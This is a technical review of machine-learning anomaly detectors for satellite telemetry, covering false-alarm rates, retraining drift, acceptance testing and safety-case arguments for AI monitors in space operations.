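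The share of anomalies matters even more. Four false alarms among 416 normal segments is a false-positive rate of about 1%. Suppose the same network were run on 100,000 segments, of which only 100 were anomalous. It would detect about 93 of them and raise about 960 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 96% to 9%, even though its detection and false-positive rates were unchanged. Precision from a benchmark therefore applies only where anomalies are about as common as in the benchmark.

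### Why almost every flag can be false

The problem is more severe for a whole spacecraft. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 parameters every 30 minutes and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings:

- 1,000 parameters × 48 scores a day = 48,000 scores a day
- 48,000 × 0.001 = 48 false flags a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month

If one real event occurs each month and the detector flags it once, 1 flag in 1,441 is correct. A real event would probably cause more than one flag. If it lasted three hours and affected five parameters, it could cause 30 flags, but 98% of all flags would still be false.

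The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.00007% to raise only one false flag a month. Improving the model that much is hardly realistic, so developers also change what counts as an alarm.

### Grouping flags into alerts

False flags often come in bursts. For example, a manoeuvre might disturb six related parameters for two hours (four scoring periods), causing 24 flags. If all false flags came in bursts of this size, merging neighbouring flags would turn 48 a day into two alerts. In a month, controllers would get 60 false alerts and one real one. That would be far easier to review, although 98% of the alerts would still be false.

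Merging too many detections can hide a real anomaly. Alcarria and colleagues merge detections less than six hours apart, a rule they say reflects advice from satellite control centres. If the 48 false flags were instead scattered evenly through the day and across unrelated parameters, this rule would merge them into one alert that never ended, and a real anomaly would not raise a separate alert. Grouping detections by subsystem first reduces this risk.

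Requiring agreement between parameters works better for scattered flags. A detector could divide the 1,000 parameters into 100 groups of ten related ones and raise an alert only if at least two in a group are flagged at the same time. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alert in one group at one time is about 45 × 0.001², or 0.0045%. With 4,800 such chances a day, the controllers would get six or seven false alerts a month instead of 1,440 flags.

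The agreement rule can miss events that affect only one parameter, which made up 32 of the 196 anomalies and rare nominal events in ESA's Mission 1. It also filters out few of the 60 bursts, because a manoeuvre disturbs several parameters at once. If the software also had the command log and could match 50 of the 60 bursts to planned operations, about 1 alert in 11 would be real.

ESA's engineers accept one false alarm the first time a new kind of rare nominal event occurs, as long as the detector does not repeat the alarm after they mark the event as harmless. Few published detectors can learn from such feedback, and doing so does not raise their main benchmark scores.

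### What a score means for a different spacecraft

A benchmark is useful for comparing methods on the same data and ruling out weak ones. If a detector cannot find events in ESA's archive without flagging thousands of normal readings, a team has little reason to expect it to do better on a harder mission. Complicated models often do not beat simple ones, and developers can use the benchmark to check whether theirs does.

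A detector's high score on one satellite is much weaker evidence of how well it will work on another. The windowed isolation forest scored 0.949 on Mission 2's small subset and below 0.001 on Mission 1's. Alcarria and colleagues found that readings varied, relative to their average, about ten times as much on Mission 2 as on Mission 1. A threshold that suits one mission may therefore be far too strict or too loose for the other. Kotowski and colleagues also warn that Telemanom's settings may not transfer.

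Teams also cannot use the scores to estimate how many alerts to expect per day. To protect confidential information, ESA stretched each mission's timeline by an undisclosed factor, so a day in the data represents less than a day in orbit. ESA's engineers chose the missions because their anomalies were hard to detect with limit checks, and included only a small selection of each satellite's parameters.

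Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt about missed faults. If a detector found all nine anomalies in Mission 2's test half, and these were a fair sample of future ones, the team could be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 72% of future anomalies. To show with the same confidence that it would catch at least 95%, the detector would have to find 59 anomalies without a miss, and Mission 2 has only 31 in total.

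## How is a detector brought into service and kept reliable?

A detector's high benchmark score on one satellite is weak evidence that it will work well on another, so each mission team has to test it on its own telemetry. The team also has to keep testing, because a detector that suited a satellite in its first year in orbit may no longer suit it by the fifth, as the satellite ages. The main example in this section is the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS), which the German Space Operations Center has used since 2022 for the radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X. ATHMoS began as research software, and its developers made it robust enough for operations after engineers found it useful in their daily work, according to *Bringing a Machine Learning Based Novelty Detection Software Tool* (Schefels, Schlag and colleagues, 2023).

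ATHMoS checks more than 1,000 parameters once a day, using telemetry already in the archive. This daily schedule suits faults that develop over days or weeks. During a pass, controllers still depend on limit checks and the spacecraft's onboard fault protection.

### How ATHMoS judges a day of telemetry

ATHMoS first cuts each parameter's telemetry into 90-minute windows, roughly one orbit long, with a new window starting every 30 minutes. It discards windows with long gaps and interpolates the rest to space the readings evenly. For continuous parameters such as temperatures, it also makes a smoothed copy. It then describes each window with simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, computed from the raw signal, the smoothed signal and the difference between them, which is mostly noise.

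A year of telemetry gives about 17,500 windows per parameter. Nobody has labelled them, so they may include old faults. ATHMoS cleans the training data by removing behaviour that appears in less than 1% of the windows (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023, *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations*). This removes short faults, but 1% of a year is more than three and a half days, so a fault that lasted a week could stay in the data as normal behaviour.

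ATHMoS compares each new window with the most similar ones in its training data and scores it from 0 to 100%. Scores above 90% count as novel. Because the windows overlap, every half hour of telemetry appears in three of them, and ATHMoS raises a high-priority flag only if all three score above 90%. This rule filters out disturbances that affect one window slightly, but a brief, large spike can still raise a flag because it changes all three windows.

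Two models score the data. One learns from the past year, and ATHMoS retrains it every week by dropping the oldest week and adding the newest. The other learns from the past month, and ATHMoS retrains it every day. The final label depends on both:

| One-year model | One-month model | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | High priority | High priority |
| High priority | Low priority | Low priority |
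| High priority | Nominal | Trending |
| Low priority | Any result | Low priority |
| Nominal | High priority | Low priority |
| Nominal | Low priority or nominal | Nominal |

Behaviour is "trending" if it is unusual for the year but familiar from the past month, as when a battery slowly degrades. Schlag and colleagues regard most such trends as nominal and do not want them to raise urgent alarms. They have good reason to limit false alarms, because there are so many parameters to monitor, but a slow fault may therefore never get a high-priority flag.

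### What three years of use changed

Engineers report odd detections on an internal wiki page and discuss them with the developers in regular meetings. Many of the changes Helmsauer and colleagues describe began with false alarms.

Smoothing was one source of false alarms in ATHMoS. The system originally used a Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of repeating waves. When the data started or stopped partway through a cycle, the smoothed curve was wrong at the edges. This caused false alarms in positional telemetry, which follows the orbit with almost no noise. The developers loaded extra data at both ends and trimmed it off afterwards, but some distortion remained. They then switched to a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a short curve to each reading and its neighbours, so errors stay local. They kept the trimming, and the false alarms at the edges almost disappeared.

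The developers found another fault in the old filter when they injected artificial anomalies into real telemetry. ATHMoS detected the anomalies but flagged far too long a period, because the filter had spread each disturbance over the surrounding data. Counting detections alone would not have revealed this. Injected anomalies are useful partly because the tester knows exactly when they start and end.

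Counters needed different treatment because their values are nearly always new. A count of received commands, for example, keeps rising until it resets. ATHMoS used to smooth counters as if they were temperatures. It now measures the smallest and largest steps between readings and how long the value stays constant, so a counter that normally rises by 1 stands out if it jumps by 500. In tests with artificial anomalies, this method found unexpected jumps and changes of slope. Fuel consumption is harder to monitor because it should never fall, but sensor noise makes it appear to fall slightly. ATHMoS uses percentiles for such parameters because a few noisy readings affect them less than the minimum and maximum.

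The evidence for all these improvements comes from plots of selected parameters. Helmsauer and colleagues do not report an overall false alarm rate from before or after the changes, so another control centre cannot tell how much work the changes saved.

Engineers can also relabel a detection as nominal, for instance if a manoeuvre caused it. After someone has verified the new label by hand, the one-month model learns from it the following night and the one-year model the following weekend. A single label rarely helps because the model needs enough similar examples, and a two-hour manoeuvre once a month fills less than 0.3% of the year. The developers are therefore working on a program that compares new detections with relabelled ones and suppresses close matches. It should save time, but it makes manual verification more important because one wrong label could hide every similar fault.

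### "All relevant anomalies"

Helmsauer and colleagues state that ATHMoS detected "all relevant anomalies within the analysed timeframe". *ATHMoS*, a poster about the system by Helmsauer, Del Moro and Schlag, makes the same claim, with a footnote stating that "there was one" relevant anomaly.

The paper and the poster may not cover exactly the same period, but if there was only one anomaly, the statement is true and gives a mission very little information. A detector that catches only 5% of anomalies would still have a 5% chance of catching a single one, so one success out of one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate is at least 5%.

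Neither document defines "relevant" or names the people who decided what was relevant. Presumably the centre's own engineers decided. They are the right people to ask, but they may have seen the tool's output first. An event that ATHMoS missed and nobody else noticed would not be counted. The unreported anomalies in ESA's archive show that engineers do overlook some events.

Other faults could have occurred that ATHMoS was unable to detect. It covers only a selection of parameters, and it had more trouble with on/off and status parameters than with temperatures and voltages. It also discards windows with gaps, so it might miss a fault that interrupted the telemetry. The French and EUMETSAT tools described below also discard incomplete data, so all of these tools need a separate alarm for missing telemetry.

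### Testing a new version

A change that improves the results for one parameter can worsen them for another, so the ATHMoS developers run automated tests before they release a change. A user uploads real and synthetic telemetry and chooses several settings, and the test system runs them all and writes a report comparing the results. Rerunning a fixed set of cases to confirm that everything that used to work still does is called regression testing, and it can only catch the kinds of errors that the cases cover.

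For larger changes, the developers planned in 2025 to install the new version in a second copy of the whole system, feed both versions the same live telemetry and compare their detections for every parameter. If the new version did better, they would switch to it and keep the old one as a backup.

Shadow operation means running a new tool on live data beside the current system without acting on its output. It exposes the tool to real gaps, manoeuvres and delays, which archived test sets may lack, and the tool's mistakes do not affect the spacecraft. A team can count the alerts and measure how long engineers take to review them.

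Shadow operation provides much weaker evidence about missed faults. If a satellite has one serious anomaly a year on average, a 12-week trial has only about a one in five chance of including any. Comparing two versions does not solve this, because a fault that both miss produces no difference between them. The trial also does not show how controllers will behave once they rely on the tool, because they do not rely on it during the trial. The team therefore has to test for missed faults using past and injected anomalies, and observe how controllers behave after the tool enters service.

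### What an acceptance record should contain

Before controllers use a detector, someone should write down what the team tested and decided. The record below is a proposal with invented figures, for a satellite with 1,000 monitored parameters.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Daily review by engineers; limit checks and the battery inspection continue |
| Exact version | Software release, settings, training dates and the periods left out of training |
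| Past anomalies | Six replayed, five found; reason for the miss |
| Injected anomalies | 200 jumps and drifts of stated sizes; slowest drift found, 0.5 °C a month |
| Shadow operation | 12 weeks with four manoeuvres and one eclipse season; 60 alerts, six of them useful |
| Judges | Names of the two engineers who rated the alerts, and the three alerts on which they disagreed |
| Search for missed faults | Anomaly reports, operators' logs and a sample of telemetry that the tool did not flag |
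| Difference from the old version | 14 alerts lost and five gained, with an explanation for each |
| Conditions for withdrawal | More than ten alerts a week, or any missed fault that the tests suggested it would find |
| Next review | After six months, or sooner if the team changes the software or how it uses the tool |

The engineers should rate at least some events before they see the detector's results. The entry on permitted use matters because the team will need stronger evidence for the same detector if it later cancels the battery inspection. With numbers like these, a reader could see that "all relevant anomalies" meant one anomaly.

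### EUMETSAT's "paranoid" detections

EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, has tried two detectors side by side on the Sentinel-3 ocean and land satellites. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) reports that both detectors reduce each parameter to its minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation per orbit. One measures how far an orbit is from the most similar past orbits. The other is an autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs its input.

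A distance-based detector and an autoencoder can disagree even when trained on the same data. In one case, a voltage's average fell while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The distance-based detector flagged every orbit with a low average. The autoencoder flagged only one, and the team could not be sure why it missed the rest. Engineers could check the distance-based result on a scatter plot, but they would probably have dismissed the autoencoder's single flag as a false alarm.

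Trollope and colleagues see a large gap between detecting novelties and detecting anomalies. They call detections of harmless novelties "paranoid" and count them, along with false detections, as a share of all detections:

paranoia = (harmless novelties + false detections) / all detections

If a tool raises 50 alerts and five are anomalies, its paranoia is 90%, however accurately it identified the novelties.

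For example, one Sentinel-3 instrument has infrared detectors that work below 80 kelvin, about −193 °C. When the cooling stops, the sensitive software can find unusual temperatures all over the spacecraft. The reaction wheels also change speed, because gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes on the satellite. Operators could then miss the detection that matters, the one for the cooler, among dozens of other correct detections.

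EUMETSAT's remedy is to label some parameters "influencers". When an influencer is abnormal, the tool ignores the parameters that follow it. The team also connected the tool to its operations schedule, because temperatures can take hours to settle after an instrument returns to its normal mode. But a separate fault in an ignored parameter could go unseen during those hours.

The approach worked well in a search for impacts by debris and tiny meteoroids. The tool looked for orbits in which at least seven of 13 attitude control parameters were unusual at once, outside known operations. It found all five impacts that the team had suspected between April 2019 and June 2024, plus nine weaker candidates. Trollope and colleagues publish no accuracy figures for general monitoring because they deliberately chose parameters with known anomalies and a lot of noise. EUMETSAT uses the results in weekly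 and monthly reports but currently considers outlier detection too noisy for the control room.

### The French and ESA-led tools

The French space agency, CNES, has used its detector NOSTRADAMUS since 2016. The program draws a boundary around past behaviour and flags whatever falls outside it. *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Fuertes, Picart and colleagues, 2016) describes its development using two real anomalies that the existing monitoring had missed. In one, a heater circuit behaved abnormally about a dozen times, starting 16 days before a low temperature forced the spacecraft to reconfigure itself. The temperature stayed well within its limits throughout the early episodes.

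The choice of statistics made a large difference. Using the usual four (minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation) on the heater's power, the tool found three of eight abnormal windows and raised 44 false alarms. Using a measure of how fast the signal oscillated, it found all eight and raised two false alarms. But CNES used these anomalies to choose the settings, so the result does not show how well the tool would find a different fault.

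One mission team then tried NOSTRADAMUS on a few dozen parameters in parallel with its existing monitoring. The engineers would file an anomaly report if a detection warranted it, so this was not strict shadow operation. They found the tool too sensitive, with up to one detection a week for the most erratic parameters. They also could not see why it had flagged something, whereas the reason for a limit-check alarm is clear. The original program gave only a yes or no, so they could not start with the worst cases. *Improving AI Monitoring of Early Life Satellites Using Transfer Learning* (Baron, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that gives a score from 0 to 100. This version still needs about a year of normal telemetry, which a newly launched satellite does not have. CNES has experimented with using data from a similar older satellite.

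AISHGO, the ESA-led project behind the monitoring suite with engineer-defined signatures, avoids part of the novelty problem by looking for anomalies that engineers already know. Engineers can check whether a signature finds the right events in old telemetry before they switch it on for new data. The signature also stays the same as the satellite ages, unless somebody edits it. However, a signature will not find a new kind of fault. Policella and colleagues point out that first-time anomalies are the exception in daily work, but no procedure exists for them.

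Another AISHGO tool predicts problems with the atomic clocks at ground stations. On records from 2019 to 2024, it identified several real problems, on average a week early, including one that the engineers had not noticed at the time. For live use, the project plans to measure the accuracy of predictions "in shadow mode until trust is achieved". The plan sets no required number of correct predictions or maximum error rate for achieving trust, and an acceptance record should include such criteria.

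### How a fault becomes normal

As a satellite ages, its healthy telemetry moves away from the training data, a change engineers call distribution shift or domain shift. This affects all detectors that learn from past data. A detector flags more and more harmless behaviour unless it is retrained, but retraining may teach it to treat a fault as normal.

Suppose a reaction wheel's bearing normally stays below 24 °C, and a detector flags anything more than 1 °C above the highest temperature in its training data. The bearing begins to wear, and its peak temperature rises by 0.2 °C a week. Without retraining, the detector raises a flag in the sixth week, at 25.2 °C, but if it is retrained every week it never does, because each week's peak is only 0.2 °C above the last. After a year the bearing reaches 34.4 °C, and the weekly-retrained detector still classifies it as normal. A limit check set at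 40 °C would take about 80 weeks to respond.

Leaving flagged data out of the training set does not protect against a slow drift that the detector never flags. ATHMoS partly addresses this by showing engineers a "trending" label. But when its one-year model retrains, it leaves out only high-priority detections, and a detection is high-priority only if the one-month model also scores the data as anomalous. Because the one-month model has already learned the slow drift, the drift can enter the one-year model's training data too. Schlag and colleagues designed the weekly update to learn gradual changes, but the program cannot distinguish harmless ageing from a developing fault.

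People can also mistakenly train a detector to treat a fault as normal. In November 2020 a temperature sensor on the outside of Sentinel-3A began to come loose. Every two months the satellite turned to observe the Moon, and each turn loosened the sensor further. When Trollope and colleagues ran their detector on the recorded data, it flagged the change from the start, 18 months before the readings became obviously wrong on 16 May 2022. They doubt that this would have helped. The values soon returned to their usual range, and satellites commonly warm with age, so an engineer would probably have dismissed the detection as oversensitive and added that winter's readings to the training data. The detector would then not have flagged similar readings in 2021 and early 2022. This account of what a team would have done is hypothetical but believable, and it shows why too many harmless alerts are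 also a safety problem.

### Safeguards against learning a fault

The simplest safeguard is to keep an old model, trained when the satellite was known to be healthy, and run it beside the retrained one. The old model would catch the worn bearing in week six, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary ageing. When EUMETSAT trained a detector on 2017 data for one Sentinel-3 temperature and tested it on data from early 2024, the detector gave all 1,290 orbits its most severe rating.

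Engineers can reduce this by predicting the ageing and subtracting it. EUMETSAT fitted a curve with a gradual warming, a yearly cycle and the Sun's 11-year cycle. With that correction, only one of the 1,290 orbits kept the severe rating, and the team confirmed it as a true detection. The result is probably too good, because the team appears to have fitted the curve to the whole record, including the months it then tested. The method could also subtract a fault if engineers fit the bearing's curve to data that includes the weeks of wear, because the wear would then become part of the expected ageing. Engineers should therefore set the expected curve in advance and justify it from the physics of the part.

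Trollope and colleagues also recommend storing the detector's score and plotting it over time. Engineers can then see a steady climb before the score crosses the threshold, which gives them time to find the cause and decide whether to retrain. Each retraining or change of settings makes the score jump, so frequent adjustments hide the trend. The team can recalculate old scores with the new version of the detector, but this takes a lot of computing.

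AISHGO's long-term monitoring checks for breaks in a parameter's trend, so it could detect the start of the bearing's warming if the change stood out from the noise. After months of warming, however, 0.2 °C a week would be the established trend. Checking other parameters may help more. Fuertes and colleagues observe that most of their real anomalies affected several measurements, and that extra friction in a wheel also heats it. An engineer who sees friction and temperature rise together has a better reason to refuse the new training data than one who sees only the temperature rise.

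The choice of training period involves a similar compromise. De Canio, Semola and De Caro (2025), in *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning*, updated a forecasting model every month on data from an ESA mission. For 42 parameters of one subsystem, the average squared error was 1.19 when the model learned only from the latest month and 0.30 when it learned from the whole history. Learning from the latest month plus a small random sample of older data also gave an error of 0.30, and used about 72% less memory than the whole history. But a model that has learned a growing fault will forecast it accurately, so a low forecast error cannot show that the model is safe to use as a fault detector.

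Two Sentinel-3A parameters behaved oddly from 2017 into 2019 for a known reason that no longer applies. EUMETSAT keeps that period out of the training data because a detector trained on it might not flag the behaviour if it returned.

A team can test whether retraining has made the detector classify telemetry from a worn bearing as normal by injecting a slow drift into archived telemetry and running the detector through a year of its usual retraining schedule. A test of a single trained model on a single day would not reveal this problem.

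## How can one argue that an AI monitor makes operations safer?

Testing a detector on past faults, injected drifts and live telemetry doesn't by itself show that it makes operations safer, because safety also depends on how controllers respond to its alerts and which of their own checks they keep. A safety case has to cover the controllers' behavior as well as the detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. Under NASA's guidance, a project should also have one before it uses AI in a safety-critical role.

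### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. For the satellite battery monitor, the claim might be "Engineers will learn of a failing cell at least two days before it endangers the mission." A strategy breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as one for each way a cell can fail. This continues until evidence, such as a test report, can support each small claim directly. The team also records the context and its assumptions, such as that telemetry reaches the monitor within 12 hours. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols.

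People who draw such a tree usually want the top claim to be true, so they can overlook a weak branch. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, as a guard against this confirmation bias. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a cell failure that the monitor missed last year. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, a perfect test score would prove little if the engineers who chose the test faults knew which ones the monitor could find.

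In eliminative argumentation, the team writes defeaters (reasons for doubt) into the argument tree beside the claims and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or a design change. The person who approves the system can then see any doubts that remain.

A useful defeater is specific. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) breaks each one down into what is wrong, where in the argument, and why. In one AI-generated example, about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam, the flaw is total reliance on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. The claim is doubtful because it assumes this system always warns in time. A control centre that relied on a single AI monitor would face the same objection.

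Viger, Joyce and colleagues built an argument for CERN's protection system from public documents. They found doubts that the documents did not describe, at negligible cost compared with building the system. CERN's engineers may already have known about these doubts. Three of the four people who developed the argument worked for Critical Systems Labs, a consultancy that specialises in this work, so a less experienced team might need longer or find fewer doubts.

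### The robotic arm study

Critical Systems Labs and MDA Space are applying eliminative argumentation to an AI monitor for a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. Gasperski and colleagues presented the argument and preliminary test results in September 2025. The team is writing the argument while it develops the monitor, according to *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club symposium in February 2026. An unanswered doubt can therefore still change the design or the tests.

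Operators on the ground check the arm's telemetry for signs of failure, using fixed rules and their own review. The AI would add a third analysis. Operators would see its results along with the others and decide what the arm should do.

The guiding principle is that adding the AI "should reduce safety risk relative to the same system without it". The argument has two branches, "bounded actions" and "net reduction in safety risk".

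The claim in the bounded actions branch is presumably that the monitor can only inform people and cannot move the arm. Engineers can check this with ordinary methods, by tracing every connection from the monitor and confirming that none leads to the command system. This restriction limits only what the software can do directly. A wrong alert could still lead the arm's operators into a mistake like that of SOHO's controllers, who switched off a working gyro after misinterpreting two sensors.

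The net reduction branch therefore has to account for the monitor's influence on people. It considers separately what happens when an anomaly is present and when none is, and it splits the first case by whether the monitor detects the anomaly. Splitting the second case in the same way gives four situations. The reasons in this table are a reconstruction of what the argument would need to cover:

| Situation | Why risk should fall or stay the same | What could defeat the argument |
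|---|---|---|
| Anomaly, and the AI flags it | Operators find out sooner | They dismiss the flag, or it comes too late |
| Anomaly, but the AI does not flag it | The rules and manual review work as before | Operators take the lack of a flag as proof that the arm is healthy |
| No anomaly and no flag | Nothing changes | After months without flags, operators check less carefully |
| No anomaly, but the AI raises a flag | Operators investigate and carry on | They stop the arm at a bad moment, or learn to ignore flags |

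Nearly all the benefit must come from the first row, and only from anomalies that operators would otherwise have missed or noticed too late. The other rows reduce risk slightly at best.

One of the doubts in the last row, that frequent false alarms could make operators less sensitive to the AI's reports, is an example from Casey and colleagues. The second row depends on whether operators keep doing their own checks as carefully as before. In the human factors part of the argument, Gasperski and colleagues include a training manual as evidence and mark the answer to one defeater as in progress. A manual is weak evidence here because it records what operators should do rather than what they do late in a long shift.

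### Metamorphic testing

The argument also needs evidence about the model itself. Conventional tests compare each output with a known right answer, but nobody can label every pattern that the arm's telemetry might contain. Metamorphic testing instead checks how the answer changes when the tester changes the input in a known way. The team has defined 15 of these rules, called metamorphic relations. Relation 12 works like this:

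1. Start with a normal event that the model correctly classifies as normal.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to Input A.
3. Check that the model now reports an anomaly. If it does not, the test fails.

Another relation adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.25 to the same input and requires the model to keep classifying the event as normal. Together, the two relations require the model to tolerate the smaller disturbance and react to the larger one, but they do not specify how it should respond to disturbances in between.

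Gasperski and colleagues listed results for five relations. On each of them, the highest-quality models failed 30 of 150 tests:

| Change to the input | Expected answer | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the time profile by 1 second either way | Still normal | False alarm |
| Shift Input B by 0.1 units either way | Still normal | False alarm |
| Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to Input A | Still normal | False alarm |
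| Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to Input B | Still normal | False alarm |
| Add 5% random outliers to both inputs, which had fewer than 2.5% | Anomaly | Missed anomaly |

A 20% failure rate is poor, especially since these tests start from events that the model had classified correctly. The share of wrong flags in service could be different, because the engineers chose the disturbances and the results do not include how often each occurs in flight. Some of the engineers' expectations could also be wrong. For example, noise of 0.25 might deserve an alarm if the sensor is normally very quiet. Gasperski and colleagues conclude only that the relations can reveal inconsistencies between what engineers expect and what a model does.

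All five counts are also the same, which is odd. If every test had failed independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of five matching counts would be about 1 in 50,000. A shared cause is more likely. Perhaps the same 30 events cause failures whatever the change, or one model in five fails every test. The team would need to know which, because it could collect more training data for difficult events but should discard a bad model.

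### Combinatorial testing

Some faults appear only when particular conditions coincide, such as a cold joint and a heavy load. Testers can look for these faults without trying every possible combination by using combinatorial testing, a method developed by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list the possible values of each input and choose a strength, *t*. The tests must include every combination of values for every group of *t* inputs.

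With three on/off inputs and a strength of 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Testing every combination would take eight tests, so the saving is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten on/off inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, but six tests can cover every pair.

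For conventional software, Gasperski and colleagues cite research that strengths up to 6 are enough to find about 99% of defects. They are still investigating whether the method can distinguish better machine-learning models from worse ones. These are their preliminary results, averaged across high-quality models on part of the operating domain:

| Strength | Test cases | Passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
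|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 (100%) | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 421.5 (95.6%) | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 1,334.9 (96.5%) | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 3,970 | 3,834.4 (96.6%) | 96.7% | 50.0% |

Sensitivity is another name for recall, while specificity is the share of normal cases that the model correctly leaves alone. At strength 2, the models passed 95.6% of the tests with a specificity of 0%, which would mean that they raised a false alarm on every normal case. Both figures can be right only if the test set contained almost no normal cases. If *N* of the 441 cases were normal and the models got all of those wrong, then

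0.957 × (441 − *N*) = 421.5

This gives an *N* of about 0.6 normal cases on average. There were apparently none at strength 1, so the 0% there is meaningless. Allowing for rounding, the same calculation gives at most 3 normal cases at strength 3 and between 5 and 15 at strength 4.

The pass rate therefore measures almost nothing except sensitivity. A program that labeled every case an anomaly would have passed all the tests at strength 1 and more than 99% at strength 2, a higher pass rate than the real models achieved. The shortage of normal cases is probably due to how the method combines values. If most of the listed values are disturbances, nearly every combination will include at least one.

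The results are more informative about missed anomalies. The models missed none at strength 1 and about 130 of nearly 4,000 at strength 4, which supports the team's observation that higher strengths begin to reveal weaknesses. The tests count rare and common combinations equally, so the 96.7% detection rate at strength 4 is not the probability that the monitor will catch the next real fault.

The team needs a separate set of normal telemetry to measure the false alarm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 normal cases would take about 3,000 independent normal cases without a false alarm.

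### AMLAS and a wildfire detector

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, offers a more complete template for the part of the argument that concerns the model. Paterson and colleagues describe its six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the system and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Turn those into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are suitable.
4. Train candidate models and choose one.
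5. Verify the chosen model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Test it in the real system and monitor it in service.

Each stage produces documents that fill in part of an argument template. If the team finds a problem in a later stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a model that looks for fires in satellite images. The model runs on board, but much the same argument could apply to a ground-based one. The two hazards are that emergency services miss a fire or respond to one that does not exist. The model must therefore find 95% of fires, place them to within six pixels (about 180 metres) and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

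The limits on missed fires and false alarms come from FIRMS, an existing fire-alert service. Like the robotic arm study, this safety case uses current practice as the standard to meet. However, the limit of 52 false alarms a month is the average for the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month. Hawkins and colleagues applied it to a detector for Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area, so false alarms could be a large share of the alerts there. They warn that false alarms might lead operators to ignore genuine alerts or switch the system off.

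In a first internal test on 1,000 small image tiles, the model raised no false alarms and missed eight fires. Hawkins and colleagues count this as finding 99.2% of fires, but that is correct only if every tile contained a fire. The model would still meet the 95% requirement if at least 160 tiles contained fires, which seems likely. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The camera takes a picture every five seconds, and each picture divides into about 1,400 tiles. Even with a second set of images from Oregon, the internal tests covered only about ten seconds of imaging, far too little to show that the model would stay within a monthly limit on false alarms. The independent verification in stage 5 would have to provide that evidence.

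AMLAS has two gaps for telemetry monitoring. First, it mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues leave methods that learn without labels, including many novelty detectors, to future work. Second, it covers only the machine-learning component. AMLAS could help show that the arm's monitor flags anomalies, but a wider safety case would have to show that operators keep checking when the monitor flags nothing.

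Paterson and colleagues also explain why the safety argument must be open to revision after deployment. A team using AMLAS for a prostate cancer diagnosis tool had to revise its hazard analysis after discovering a new hazard during clinical use. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Similarly, an arm monitor could correctly raise an alarm but highlight only one of three failing joints, and an accuracy score based on alarms alone would count this as a success.

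### Borrowing from the car industry

The car industry already has a published specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), which applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Its August 2024 draft has a chapter on assurance arguments, an example argument for models trained on labelled data, and a section on periodically re-evaluating the argument once the system is in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for each project to build its own safety argument, because ISO considers it impossible to list detailed requirements that would make any AI system safe enough. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, recommend it to other industries as an interim solution. They work for Critical Systems Labs, which has a commercial interest in such arguments, but space projects do need something to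 use until ECSS publishes its own machine-learning standard.

The most useful parts of ISO/PAS 8800 for a telemetry monitor's safety case would be those on data, testing and operation. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS supported the specification's development, so it is not an independent check on AMLAS. It is also about AI on board a vehicle, so a mission team would have to work out for itself how the monitor's advice affects a control room. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so a contract that cites it should name the edition.

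### What evidence would show that risk falls?

MDA Space's top claim compares operations with and without the AI, so the most direct evidence would come from an experiment that makes the same comparison. Some crews could work simulated shifts with the monitor while others work without it, all facing the same faults. The researchers would measure how often the crew, rather than the monitor, makes the arm safe in time. The crews with the monitor should already have used it for several weeks, because people need time to form habits of relying on it.

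If crews missed 10% of faults without the monitor and 5% with it, such an experiment would need roughly 430 simulated faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Putting many faults into each shift would save time, but crews would then expect them and watch more closely than they do in real operations.

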